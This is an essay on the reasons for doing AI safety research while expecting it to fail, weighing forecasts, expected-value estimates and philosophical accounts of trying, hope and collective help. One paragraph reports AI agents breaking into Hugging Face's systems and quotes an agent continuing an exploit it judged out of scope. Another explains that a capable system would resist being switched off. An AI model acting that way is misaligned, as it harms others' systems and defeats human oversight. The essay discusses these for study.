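# Reasons for working on AI safety research without expecting it to make AI safe

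## What it means not to expect AI safety research to succeed

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. Its best-known branch is alignment, getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Another branch, evaluations, tests what a system can do and how it behaves. Interpretability researchers study a system's inner workings to learn why it behaves as it does. Many people in the field do this work without expecting any of it to make AI safe. Some think the results will come too late, others that AI will turn out safe anyway or that the outcome depends on politics. It is not obvious whether they are right to do the work regardless.

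Some of the reasons they might have appear in a short exchange on an online forum, under a post by the computer scientist Aaron Roth, *Takeoff Speed: Simple Asymptotics in a Toy Model*. Roth asked whether it was premature to worry about machines far more capable than people when "We aren't even that good at making product recommendations". The usual answer was that such machines might arrive suddenly through an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system does AI research, becomes more intelligent, does the research faster, and so on. Roth examined that answer with a model that assumes research accumulates at a rate proportional to the system's intelligence (dR/dt = I) and intelligence depends on the stock of research (I = f(R)). If each unit of research adds the same amount of intelligence, as with f(R) = R, intelligence grows exponentially. If returns diminish, as with f(R) = R^a for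 any a between 0 and 1, growth is only polynomial, and it is linear when a = 1/2. Roth thought diminishing returns far more likely. One commenter objected that a clever trick usually improves efficiency by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, which would bring the fast growth back, and Roth agreed that this made his exponential case more plausible.

Another commenter, who signed as Jacob, was very uncertain about a fast take-off, and his median guess was that advanced AI was about fifty years away. He listed his reasons for caring about AI safety anyway. The conceptual problems might take ten to thirty years to solve, so work had to start early, and many of them had smaller versions that researchers could work on immediately. A fast take-off might still happen, which would make the problem important enough to think about now. Systems well below human ability could also do harm, through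 unemployment, cyber-warfare, autonomous weapons and shifts of power between states and corporations, though Jacob guessed that most people on the forum had other reasons for caring. Roth called these good reasons and added that, as a theorist, he was "very happy to think about interesting problems even if they don't have immediate impact".

Neither man predicted that the research would fail, so their exchange is not evidence about people who do. It does include a hedge, a claim that the research is useful in the near term, and an admission of interest, none of which depends on predicting success.

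Roth later did alignment theory himself, with four co-authors, in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can yet build a perfectly aligned model, so the paper examines whether a user could do nearly as well with several badly aligned ones. The main condition is that the user's preferences lie close to some weighted mix of the systems' preferences. In the paper's example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each biased towards a different company's drugs. Since every drug has one maker, the biases cancel in the average, and under the paper's assumptions competition between the systems gives the doctor about as much as a perfectly aligned system would. This is safety research for a world in which efforts to align individual systems have fallen short.

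### What the research set out to do

The worry predates the field. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that before giving a machine a goal, people had better be sure it is "the purpose which we really desire". A system that optimises hard for a stated objective may reach it by means that nobody wanted. As Roth explained in his post, switching the system off is not a dependable remedy. A system does worse on its objective when it is off, so a sufficiently capable one would take steps to stay on. Researchers use the term "corrigibility" for the problem of designing a system that neither blocks nor presses its own off switch.

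In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classed the attack as a misalignment incident. In a message quoted by Großmann, one agent wrote that the exploit was outside the intended scope. It also noted that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were using the exploit, and concluded that the agents should continue.

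The original ambition went well beyond preventing incidents of that size. According to *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 news article in Transformer, many people working with AI thought for most of the 2010s that humanity might have to solve alignment at the first attempt or face extinction. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the few frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. These companies do safety research as well as capabilities research, meaning research that makes AI systems more capable, whatever its effect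 on safety.

"Making AI safe" suggests a finished state, which not everyone thinks is possible. Großmann argues that human values differ between people and change over time, partly because of AI itself, so they offer no fixed target. He also argues that no general procedure can certify how a complex system will behave in every situation, and that well-aligned systems can still do harm through their interactions with each other and with institutions. His argument about certification relies on worst-case results from complexity theory, and he grants that narrow, well-specified problems can be solved. Those results are evidence against a guarantee of safety but not against improvement, and Großmann himself regards alignment as an important way of controlling risk.

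Success might also be hard to recognise. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it could be hard to know whether the field is reducing the danger. A researcher who says "my research won't make AI safe" may therefore mean only that nobody will ever be able to say the job is done.

### Four beliefs behind one remark

Usually, though, the remark carries a forecast, and the people who make it can have very different forecasts in mind.

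One reason not to expect success is that the field may be too late. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), fears that researchers will not have enough time to try, fail and correct themselves before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate of the risk of extinction as above 95%, against a mean of 14.4% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. MIRI, once a centre of technical research, now calls for a halt to AI development until somebody has solved alignment. Someone who expects the field to be too late may still think it could solve the problem given another thirty years.

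The opposite forecast is that AI will be safe anyway. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso writes that alignment with what users intend "is basically happening", though he is not fully convinced. He has since left his job in AI safety. According to Transformer, his reasons are that language models learn to understand human values from their training text, and that progress has been smooth enough for researchers to fail many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress.

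Someone who expects AI to be "safe anyway" may be assuming that researchers will keep applying and repairing today's methods. In that case, their work is necessary and only extra work is superfluous. None of it is necessary if AI would be safe even if they all stopped. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, warns against letting optimism lead to idleness: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn't mean it's solved." He also points out that today's models are not yet really superhuman, so researchers have not had to oversee systems more intelligent than themselves.

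A researcher can also expect the field to succeed but think their own share in the success will be tiny. This is true of most people in most large undertakings, such as eradicating a disease or winning an election. Because the belief is about the researcher's own role, it is compatible with any forecast about AI.

Lastly, the outcome may depend more on politics than on technique. Stuart Russell, an AI professor, thinks that companies could build safe AI but will not do so without regulation, since they would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk society accepts from nuclear reactors. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, has written that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety work, could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Großmann reaches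 a similar position because he has doubts about alignment itself. He wants technical work to complement political and institutional measures, not replace them.

People who hold these different beliefs have reason to do different things. Someone who thinks the field is too late has reason to look for ways to gain more time. If politics will decide the outcome, research that gives regulators usable evidence may be worth more than a better training method. Someone convinced that AI will be safe by default might do more good in another field. Believing that one's own share is small doesn't help someone choose what to do until they know how much is at stake.

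### The chance of safety and the difference one person makes

Someone who holds any of the four beliefs could make the same mistake of judging the value of the work by the chance of a good outcome. Imagine a pessimistic researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance that AI turns out safe, and an optimistic one who thinks there is a 95% chance. Real estimates are similar. Yudkowsky puts the risk of extinction above 95%, which leaves less than a 5% chance of survival, and Dalrymple's range leaves 92 to 95%. Suppose each researcher's whole career raises the chance of safe AI by 0.001 percentage points, from 2.000% to 2.001% for the pessimist and from 95.000% to 95.001% for the optimist.

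The marginal effect of a person's work is the difference it makes to the chance of a good outcome, compared with that person not doing it. For both researchers it is 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. The expected value of their work can be calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by the change in its probability, then adding the results. If we count only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and suppose that unsafe AI would kill them all, each career saves 80,000 lives in expectation. Neither researcher will be able to point to anything that their own work changed, though the pessimist will very probably see things go wrong and the optimist will very probably see them go right. The high chance of failure is no better an argument against the pessimist's career than the high chance of success is against the optimist's.

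The example assumes that the two effects are equal. In real life nobody has measured them, and the reason the chance is low or high often affects how much a person can change it. Suppose that safety requires both a technique that works and governments willing to impose it, and that these have independent chances of 90% and 10%. The chance of safety is then 9%. A researcher who raises the chance of the technique by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to the chance of safety, while a campaigner who raises the chance of political will by the same amount adds 0.9. On these numbers, the person who says that politics decides the outcome has a good argument for changing jobs, but that argument is about where effort has the most effect and doesn't depend on the overall chance being low.

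Some arguments about effort use log odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In log odds, the pessimist's 0.001 points is about 2.4 times as large a shift as the optimist's. So if a career's work moved the log odds by the same amount whatever the starting probability, it would add more probability at 95% than at 2%, and the most at 50%. The definition doesn't settle whether research behaves like that, which is a question of fact.

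A person's marginal effect also depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If an equally good candidate would have filled a researcher's post, the researcher has added much less than the full value of their research, and perhaps nothing.

### Motive, justification and expectation

An expectation is what a person thinks will happen, a motive is what moves them to act, and a justification is what would make their choice right, whether or not they have thought of it. The three can be completely unrelated. A researcher may expect failure, take the job because the puzzles are absorbing, and be justified by a small marginal effect she never considered. Another may join out of real concern for humanity and have no justification, because the project he joins mainly helps a company build more dangerous systems.

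Motives are harder to establish than expectations. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the reasons people give for what they do, which may differ from what caused them to do it. Motivated reasoning, the habit of accepting arguments because they support what one already wants to do, widens this gap. A theorist who likes hard problems, for example, will tend to find arguments for working on them convincing. That does not make the arguments wrong, and it would be unfair to Roth to treat his candour about enjoying the subject as grounds for suspicion. But a person's sincerity and good arguments are not enough to show why they acted.

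People who don't expect AI safety research to succeed may have several motives for doing it. The most direct is a small chance of success, which they take seriously because so much depends on it. Another is usefulness to others. Safety research can prevent harm from present-day systems, and it can have indirect value, meaning the good it does other than by making AI safe itself, such as informing regulators. Some people find the work interesting. Others are hedging, which means choosing work that keeps some value if their main belief about AI is wrong, as Jacob did when he allowed for a fast take-off that he was far from sure of. Some say they have a duty to try, whatever the odds. Safety research can also bring money or standing, as other skilled professions can, but people have an obvious reason to leave this out when they explain their motives.

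## Arguments from small chances and uncertain scenarios

A researcher who expects AI safety research to fail can still defend doing it on the basis of expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that a field of 1,000 people lowers the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Each person's equal share of that reduction is 1 in 100,000, or 80,000 lives in expectation for a population of 8 billion. This estimate is the same whether or not humanity is likely to survive.

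The expected benefit depends heavily on whether the work helps at all. A company that intends to release a model once the risk looks low enough may release it sooner because of safety research, and if the research has only made the model look safe, the public is worse off. Suppose a researcher's work has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. The expected benefit is then 0.6 × 80,000 minus 0.4 × 80,000, or 16,000 lives. If the chance of helping is 50%, the expected benefit is zero, and at 45% there is an expected loss of 8,000 lives. Each percentage point of confidence that the work helps adds 1,600 lives to the expected benefit, so a person deciding whether to join the field has more to gain from studying whether the work would help than from refining a forecast of whether humanity survives.

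The estimate of 16,000 lives also depends on the researcher never finding out whether the work is helpful or harmful. If the researcher finds out a quarter of the way through a career, and stops if the work is harmful, the first quarter is worth 4,000 lives and the rest 36,000 (three quarters of 0.6 × 80,000), or 40,000 in all. Some people therefore argue for carrying on with safety research while its value is in doubt, since a research programme is easier to stop than to start. But people whose salaries depend on a programme seldom stop it, and outsiders often can't judge whether they should. For a researcher who would carry on regardless, the estimate remains 16,000.

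### Unequal shares, crowding and other jobs

People in a research field don't contribute equally. If 100 of the 1,000 people produce nine tenths of the benefit, each of them accounts for 720,000 expected lives and each of the other 900 for about 8,900. A newcomer who has no idea which group they will end up in can still use the average. After some years, most people have some idea, and many of them should lower their estimate.

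The average also overstates what one more person adds if people do the easiest and most useful work first. If the field's effect grows with the square root of its size, the kind of diminishing return Roth used in his model of AI research, the 1,001st researcher adds half the average, or 40,000 lives before any allowance for harm. Crowding varies by topic. Greenblatt told Transformer that the basic methods of scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones, had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. A newcomer to a neglected topic like that may add more than the average.

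Partly solving alignment might turn out to be worth nothing, in which case one more researcher matters only if their work lets the field finish in time. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) compares the person-years that alignment might take with those spent on earlier engineering efforts, and places it above making steam engines safe and probably below the Apollo programme. The paper's rough guess is that the work is 10–20% done and, at the present rate, will not be finished before superintelligence arrives. But one more researcher could still have a small chance of making the difference, because nobody knows how much work is needed. Suppose the problem needs between 10,000 and 110,000 person-years, with every total equally likely, and the field will manage 50,000 in time. A researcher who adds ten more has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference, though the chance would be zero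 if the field were going to manage only 5,000.

The expected-value argument for working on AI safety still holds when the chance of success is low, but it fails if nothing people do can change that chance, because each researcher's expected contribution is then zero. *Have we already lost?* (2026) asks whether the field has passed a point after which disaster is likely and "effectively outside of our control". Its author has grown more pessimistic but still answers no.

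Finally, the person could do something else. Suppose that an effective health charity saves a life for every $5,000 it receives, which is close to the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates for its best programmes, and that someone in a well-paid job gives it $2 million over a career. That saves 400 people. Research with an expected benefit of 16,000 lives does far more good, and would remain the better choice unless the researcher's net effect fell below 1 in 20 million. Other work on the same risk is a closer competitor. If the same person could save 12,000 lives in expectation by campaigning for regulation, choosing research gains only 4,000, and no one can estimate either figure well enough to be sure that research is better.

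### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should therefore aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. The date made readers wonder how much of this he meant. In the Q&A at the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies that of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, and tells the reader to decide by working out what is true.

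Jeffrey Ladish, who wrote the best-known reply, had heard Yudkowsky make nearly all the same points on other days. In Ladish (2022), *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he suggests the "MIRI announces" part may have been the joke and is fairly sure most of the rest was serious. He is less sure about a passage telling readers not to get their hopes up, though it fits other things Yudkowsky was writing at the time.

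In practice, the post is about how to stay motivated when survival is very unlikely. Yudkowsky wrote that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%", after rounding, and that few people can motivate themselves with that. He proposed that they measure their progress in log odds instead, with one "bit" of dignity for each doubling of humanity's odds of survival. One bit raises a 1% chance of survival (odds of 1 to 99) to about 2% (2 to 99), and a 50% chance (1 to 1) to about 67% (2 to 1).

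| Chance of survival before | After one bit | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives gained, out of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 8 million |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 78 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.3 billion |
| 95% | 97.4% | 2.4 | 195 million |

A bit is the same amount of progress in every row, but it is worth about 17 times as much at 50% as at 1%. Log odds can therefore keep a pessimist's spirits up, because they register any progress a project makes, but they don't show how much the work is worth compared with other work. Yudkowsky seems to have recognized this in his own life. He recalled that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when the chance of survival looked to be around 50%, and said that he was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. If a year of effort produces roughly the same number of bits whatever the starting point,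 it makes sense to work harder when the chance is around 50% than when it is much lower.

He was just as concerned to stop people from pretending that a favourite plan will work on the grounds that everyone dies anyway if it fails. A plan's value does lie in the circumstances where it makes a difference, but those circumstances have to be weighted by how likely they are. Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects. The first adds one percentage point to the chance of survival if a particular breakthrough arrives, and nothing otherwise. The breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening. The second project adds 0.02 points either way. A researcher who assumes the breakthrough will happen will judge the first project fifty times better, but its expected benefit is half that of the second.

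Yudkowsky also objected that, in practice, people rarely make only one such assumption. They assume away each new obstacle, and after four assumptions with a 20% chance each, they are planning for a world with a probability of 0.16%. He thought that an untested scheme that looks 40% likely to work has almost no chance after a realistic allowance for surprises, and that desperate schemes also do damage and draw people away from work that fits the facts. In his view, if humanity does survive, it will be because of some unexpected luck that people who had stayed clear-headed were in a position to use. He ruled out lying and other breaches of ethics because they would ruin the trust people would need to take advantage of any luck.

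These arguments count against pessimists who reason like gamblers, but not against the original calculation. A researcher who claims a 1 in 100,000 effect assumes nothing false, provided the estimate is honest.

### Playing to outs, and succeeding without dignity

Ladish accepted the strategy but disliked the name "dying with dignity", which depressed him because it made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. He preferred "playing to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind works out which unlikely draws could still win the game and prepares for one of them. In AI safety, he thought, this would mostly mean looking for outs, since he didn't know of any himself. He insisted that it did not justify comfortable assumptions. A researcher could reasonably work on something that has to go right in any successful plan,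 even while doubting that the other parts would be ready in time.

That last suggestion describes well what many pessimistic researchers do, and it can be sound, but its value depends on the other parts. If a plan needs five independent things to go right, each with a 30% chance, it succeeds about once in 400 tries. A researcher who raises one of those chances from 30% to 31% increases the plan's chance of success by less than 0.01 percentage points.

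Several commenters on the post objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody in real life knows all their outs, so a person pursuing one chance may ruin others they never noticed. One commenter pictured a hundred people playing to a hundred different outs and getting in each other's way. Another pointed out that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few people with reckless plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish agreed that this was a danger but thought it was a bigger problem that people had stopped trying to come up with plans. A leading alignment researcher had just told him that hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail had hurt their motivation. One reader defended "dignity", arguing that people may be able to sense which of two plans is more dignified even when both appear to have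 a 0% chance of working. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about whether people can do this.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disputed the forecast itself. In a 2023 reply, "Success without dignity", he argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. Systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Companies might make substantial progress with simple measures, such as training some AI systems to argue that others are dangerous, or searching hard for inputs that make a model misbehave. If such measures produced many aligned systems before there were many misaligned ones, the aligned systems could help with research and security. Karnofsky admitted that he could be wrong in several ways. For example, AI might quickly become far more capable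 than its supervisors, or a few misaligned systems might be able to do more damage than many aligned ones could prevent. He thought each possibility was plausible but none was more likely than not.

Karnofsky's position has quite different consequences for the individual researcher from Yudkowsky's. If the chance of survival is somewhere in the middle, many kinds of small improvement are worth making without waiting for a genius, including better communication, security, monitoring and relations with regulators. Karnofsky suspected that the belief in a needed miracle suited people who would rather do pure intellectual work than deal with public relations, though he said he disliked making accusations of that sort. His argument depends on his claim about where humanity stands on the curve. He bases that claim on being able to picture a lucky outcome and on not having heard a convincing proof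 that luck won't be enough. Those reasons are weak support for any particular probability of survival, but better support for not being certain of doom.

### When a chance is too small to act on

Some people will accept every step so far and still feel that no one should decide how to spend forty years based on a 1 in 100,000 chance. Yudkowsky named the extreme form of this worry in 2007, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging", in 2009. A mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return with a larger sum. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal so many extra days of happy life that, even at the minute probability Pascal gives it, the offer is worth more than the wallet. Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands the wallet over. Maximising expected value looks like a bad rule if anyone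 can exploit it by naming a large enough number.

Philosophers call the view that causes Pascal's problem "fanaticism". It holds that for any good you could have for certain, and any probability above zero, there is some greater good such that having that probability of getting it is better. Hayden Wilkinson defends this view in "In Defense of Fanaticism" (2022), mainly by showing what follows from rejecting it. Saving one life for certain seems worse than a gamble that is very slightly less than certain but would save vastly more people. That gamble seems worse than another with a slightly lower chance of saving a far larger number, and so on. If each gamble is better than the option before it, the last is better than saving one life for certain, even though its chance of success is minute. To stop the sequence, a person must say that at some point a slight drop in probability outweighs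 any increase in the number of lives saved, however large. Wilkinson finds that harder to believe than fanaticism. Others conclude that one of the steps must be wrong, even if they can't say which.

AI safety researchers mostly don't need to settle that dispute, because their case doesn't look much like the mugging. They don't think the danger they work on is remote. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation post reached a mass audience, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the public's alarm at learning that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. These estimates are opinions and could be badly wrong, but the researchers reached them by thinking about a technology that exists, whereas the mugger chose his number to win the argument.

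But a large risk doesn't make one person's effect on it large. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below 1 in 10,000 as zero, since this was roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, which such men ignore. By that standard, the researcher should disregard a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference, and nearly every voter should disregard the chance of deciding an election. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Bradley Monton, a present-day philosopher who also favours ignoring very small chances, put his cut-off near 1 in 2 quadrillion, and every researcher in these examples has a chance far above that.

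Any cut-off of this kind also gives bad results when many people apply it. If each of the 1,000 researchers rounds a 1 in 100,000 effect down to zero and leaves, the whole one-point cut in extinction risk is lost, which means 80 million more deaths in expectation. No one would call that cut negligible if a single organisation could make it, and it is hard to see why it should be negligible when 1,000 people each do a part.

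Some versions of the case do deserve the comparison with Pascal's wager. Suppose someone puts humanity's chance of survival at one in a billion and believes the field could double it. Each researcher's share is then one in a trillion, which is worth 0.008 of a life if we count only people now alive. On those numbers, the work looks worthwhile only if we also count the enormous number of people who might live in the future. The argument then relies on a huge prize to make up for a tiny chance, as Pascal's did. The same is true when a researcher admits to having almost no effect but appeals to trillions of descendants.

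For more ordinary pessimists, I think the weak point is knowledge rather than principle. Nobody can tell a 1 in 100,000 effect from a 1 in 50 million effect by looking at their own work, and the comparison with charitable giving depends on which it is. People who choose a career by comparing estimates like these will also tend to pick the one whose estimate is most inflated. A researcher can reduce the problem by asking whether anyone has used the work and what they did with it, which is easier to check than a probability of saving the world.

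### Hedging, for pessimists and optimists

The examples so far have used a single figure for the field's effect, but most people give some weight to several pictures of the future. An optimist might be 90% sure that AI will be safe whatever researchers do, and think that in the remaining 10% of cases a field of 1,000 researchers would lower the risk by ten percentage points. Averaged over all the cases, the field lowers the risk by one point, and each researcher's equal share is again 1 in 100,000. A pessimist who is 90% sure that humanity is doomed, and thinks the field could lower the risk by ten points otherwise, gets the same answer. Both have a reason to do the research, even though it would be pointless if their main belief were true. This differs from the pretence that Yudkowsky condemned, because neither of them treats the 10% as if it were 100%.

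*AI Survival Stories* (2026) divides the ways humanity might survive AI into four. Scientific barriers could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research that would lead to extremely powerful AI. If such systems are built, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the ones that would. The paper argues that these stories face different challenges and call for different responses. Alignment research aims to shape the systems' goals and would add little to the chance of survival in a world with a lasting ban. A good test for dangerous behaviour would help people detect dangerous systems and could also help persuade a government to impose a ban. If scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, neither alignment research nor testing would help prevent extinction, though both might still make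 weaker systems safer.

Hedging across scenarios like these can reduce the expected benefit of research. Suppose one project adds 3 in 100,000 to the chance of survival in a scenario that the researcher thinks is 50% likely, and nothing otherwise, while another adds 1 in 100,000 in every scenario. The first is better in expectation, by 1.5 to 1. A person who cares only about expected lives should choose it and accept the even chance of having wasted their time. The second is better if the true probability of the favoured scenario is below one third.

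Hedging suits people who distrust their own forecasts, as most people in AI safety have reason to. It also happens unintentionally in a crowded field, because once hundreds of people are preparing for one scenario, the next person may add more by preparing for another they consider less likely.

### Two forecasts and one more researcher

Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance of extinction to 5–8% in January 2026. In Dalrymple and Alfour's *Dialogue* (2026), he proposed that recent language models had grasped what it means to be good, whereas earlier ones only mirrored human values. He expected such systems to become better still as they improved themselves. But he still considered a 5–8% risk "unacceptable and worthy of more effort to reduce", as he told Vals in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026).

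By July he had left the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and lowered the figure again, to less than 5%. In *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he divided the remaining probability among five dangers of roughly one percentage point each. One was that he was wrong about AI systems tending towards wisdom. The others were a catastrophic biological attack, a military strike with an untested AI weapon, a war between two powerful coalitions, and an economy in which solar farms take up the land that people need for food.

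On these numbers, alignment researchers can work on only about one percentage point of risk. If 1,000 people could halve it, each person's equal share would be a reduction of 1 in 200,000, or 40,000 lives in expectation, which is still a lot for one career. But someone who accepted Dalrymple's list might do as much good by working on vaccines and protective equipment, both of which he recommended, or on an agreement between the United States and China to limit misuse. Other people have little reason to adopt his figure, since his evidence comes largely from long conversations with the models, and he concedes that he cannot pass it on.

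Some of Dalrymple's advice would also make things worse if he were mistaken. He favours letting AI systems do more to improve themselves, because he expects this to make them better as well as more capable. Vals asked whether it was wise to rely on such impressions rather than pause, since a pause might lower the risk under many different views of AI. Dalrymple had already argued that a pause would now be dangerous, because openly available models were close to having dangerous abilities and the world needed well-aligned AI to defend itself. Someone less sure than he is that the models are good could agree with him about vaccines and still refuse to speed up self-improvement.

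In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates a 7% chance of an AI takeover under Plan A, in which international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and a 75% chance under Plan E, in which there is almost no dedicated effort. "It seems to me like risk is very elastic to how much people try," Greenblatt told Transformer. His 7% is similar to Dalrymple's 5–8%, but Dalrymple assumed no further progress on alignment, whereas Greenblatt's figure is the risk that might remain if the world tried extremely hard.

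If he is right, another researcher would have plenty to do. If technical research accounted for just one of the 68 percentage points between the two plans, each of 1,000 researchers would again have a 1 in 100,000 share. But the plans also differ in time and political will, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of a researcher. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into two plans in between. In Plan C, a leading AI company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company has limited computing power and little support. One more capable person could matter a good deal to a team like that. Under Plan E there is hardly a team to join, and he recommends working on building political will instead.

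## Arguments that do not depend on success

A researcher can accept that a small chance of success could justify her work and still be unable to apply that reasoning, because she can't tell whether her own chance of making a difference is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 50 million. Some people would do the work anyway. They may think that it is reasonable to attempt something without expecting to achieve it, that taking part matters even if no single contribution decides the outcome, or that they have a duty to act. Philosophers have examined all of these ideas, mostly using other examples, such as running marathons, voting and eating chicken.

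### Trying, intending and hoping

Trying means taking steps towards a result, and a person can do that while expecting to fail, as long as she thinks the steps might work. A doctor, for example, may try to revive a patient whose heart stopped twenty minutes ago. Intending requires more. Someone who intends to run a marathon in May has decided to run and plans around it, and many philosophers think she can't do that while believing that she won't run. On this view, a researcher who expects failure can try to make AI safe, but she can intend only the things she thinks she will actually do, such as finishing an experiment.

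The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues in *Evidence and Agency* (2015) that a person who sincerely resolves to do something ought to believe that she will do it, even against the evidence, provided that it is up to her. He defines something as up to us if we will not fail as long as we try and keep trying. A smoker who resolves to quit may therefore treat relapse figures as a warning of how hard quitting will be, but not as a prediction about herself. In the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, he adds that promising the impossible is quite different from promising the difficult, because the impossible is not up to us.

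Making AI safe is not up to any one researcher. However hard she tries, the outcome will still depend on rival companies, governments and the technology itself, so Marušić's argument doesn't entitle her to believe she will succeed. It does apply to the parts of the work she controls, such as finishing a study or publishing a disappointing result.

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, think a person can sincerely commit herself to a goal she thinks she has a low chance of reaching, as long as she believes that success is possible. Their example is a student who turns down a well-paid job and moves across the country for a PhD that many people in her programme never finish.

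Morton and Paul are mainly interested in what happens after someone commits to a goal. People often abandon a goal because setbacks have convinced them that they won't reach it, not because they have stopped valuing it. Morton and Paul argue that someone who has committed herself may reasonably demand stronger evidence than an impartial observer would before she lowers her estimate of her chances. Evidence about the distant future usually leaves room for more than one reasonable view, and a person who lost confidence at every rejection would never finish anything hard. The committed person must still adjust her plans after a setback, and if the bad news keeps coming she must eventually give up her optimism. Commitment also doesn't change the meaning of what she already knew. An adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes can't make it rational to expect a career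 as a world-class runner by resolving to have one.

This helps some pessimists in AI safety more than others. A researcher who was hopeful when she joined, and then saw two projects fail, can reasonably keep her estimate of the chance of success unchanged for a while. One who expected failure from the start has no such optimism to maintain. She can still commit herself, but whether she should stay depends on what else she could do. Morton and Paul point out that even someone who values her goal above every alternative can be irrational to continue if her chance of reaching it has fallen far enough and she is giving up other good things she would probably achieve. They also think persistence suits people who would be all right if they failed. A researcher with savings and a software career to go back to can wait longer for results than one whose visa depends on her grant.

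In *No Grit without Freedom*, Marušić (2022) objects that Morton and Paul's account rewards people for not thinking. If commitment can't change how a person reads evidence she has already weighed, then the less she considered beforehand, the more room she has to be stubborn afterwards. Morton and Paul can reply, in part, that nobody can foresee everything a long project will involve, so even careful people meet evidence they could not have weighed in advance.

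Marušić's own explanation is based on how much control a person has over the outcome. He compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a leading journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine at similar odds. Persistence seems reasonable for the student, whose efforts affect the result, but foolish for the gambler, who has no influence once he has paid. By that standard, a safety researcher is like the student when she improves a method, and more like the gambler when she counts on governments to require its use.

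A person can hope to succeed while expecting to fail. Adrienne Martin's *How We Hope* (2013) holds that a person who hopes for something wants it, thinks it possible but not certain, and regards the chance as good enough to let her desire guide some of her thoughts and plans. Two patients may give an experimental drug the same 1% chance of curing them, and only one of them may pin her hopes on it. *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2021) treats hope as something that can sustain effort, alongside willpower and resilient belief.

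Morton and Paul doubt that hope can justify carrying on. They say that a person who acts on hope while believing she will fail is like someone keeping two sets of books. In their view, hope makes most sense in what Martin calls trials, such as grave illness or unjust imprisonment, where people have no good alternative. An AI safety researcher is only partly in that position. Like everyone else, she can't leave a world that contains advanced AI, so it is reasonable for her to hope that it turns out well. But she can leave her job, and that hope is not a reason to stay if she achieves nothing there.

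### Helping without being decisive

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues in "How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference" (2017) that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it. In a 2016 post about her research on *Featured Philosop-her*, she gives the example of someone voting for Hillary Clinton against Donald Trump. The voter doesn't expect her ballot to decide the result, but she still thinks of it as doing something towards getting Clinton elected. Nefsky believes the voter is right.

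She does not count every causal contribution as help. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out the two conditions. It must be possible that the outcome will fail to occur at least partly because too few people act this way, and possible that it will occur at least partly because enough do. Asker gives the example of passengers bailing out a sinking ship with buckets. If the ship has infallible pumps that will start just in time, the bailing is superfluous, even if it happens to keep the ship afloat. Without the pumps, each bucketful helps, although no single one saves the ship.

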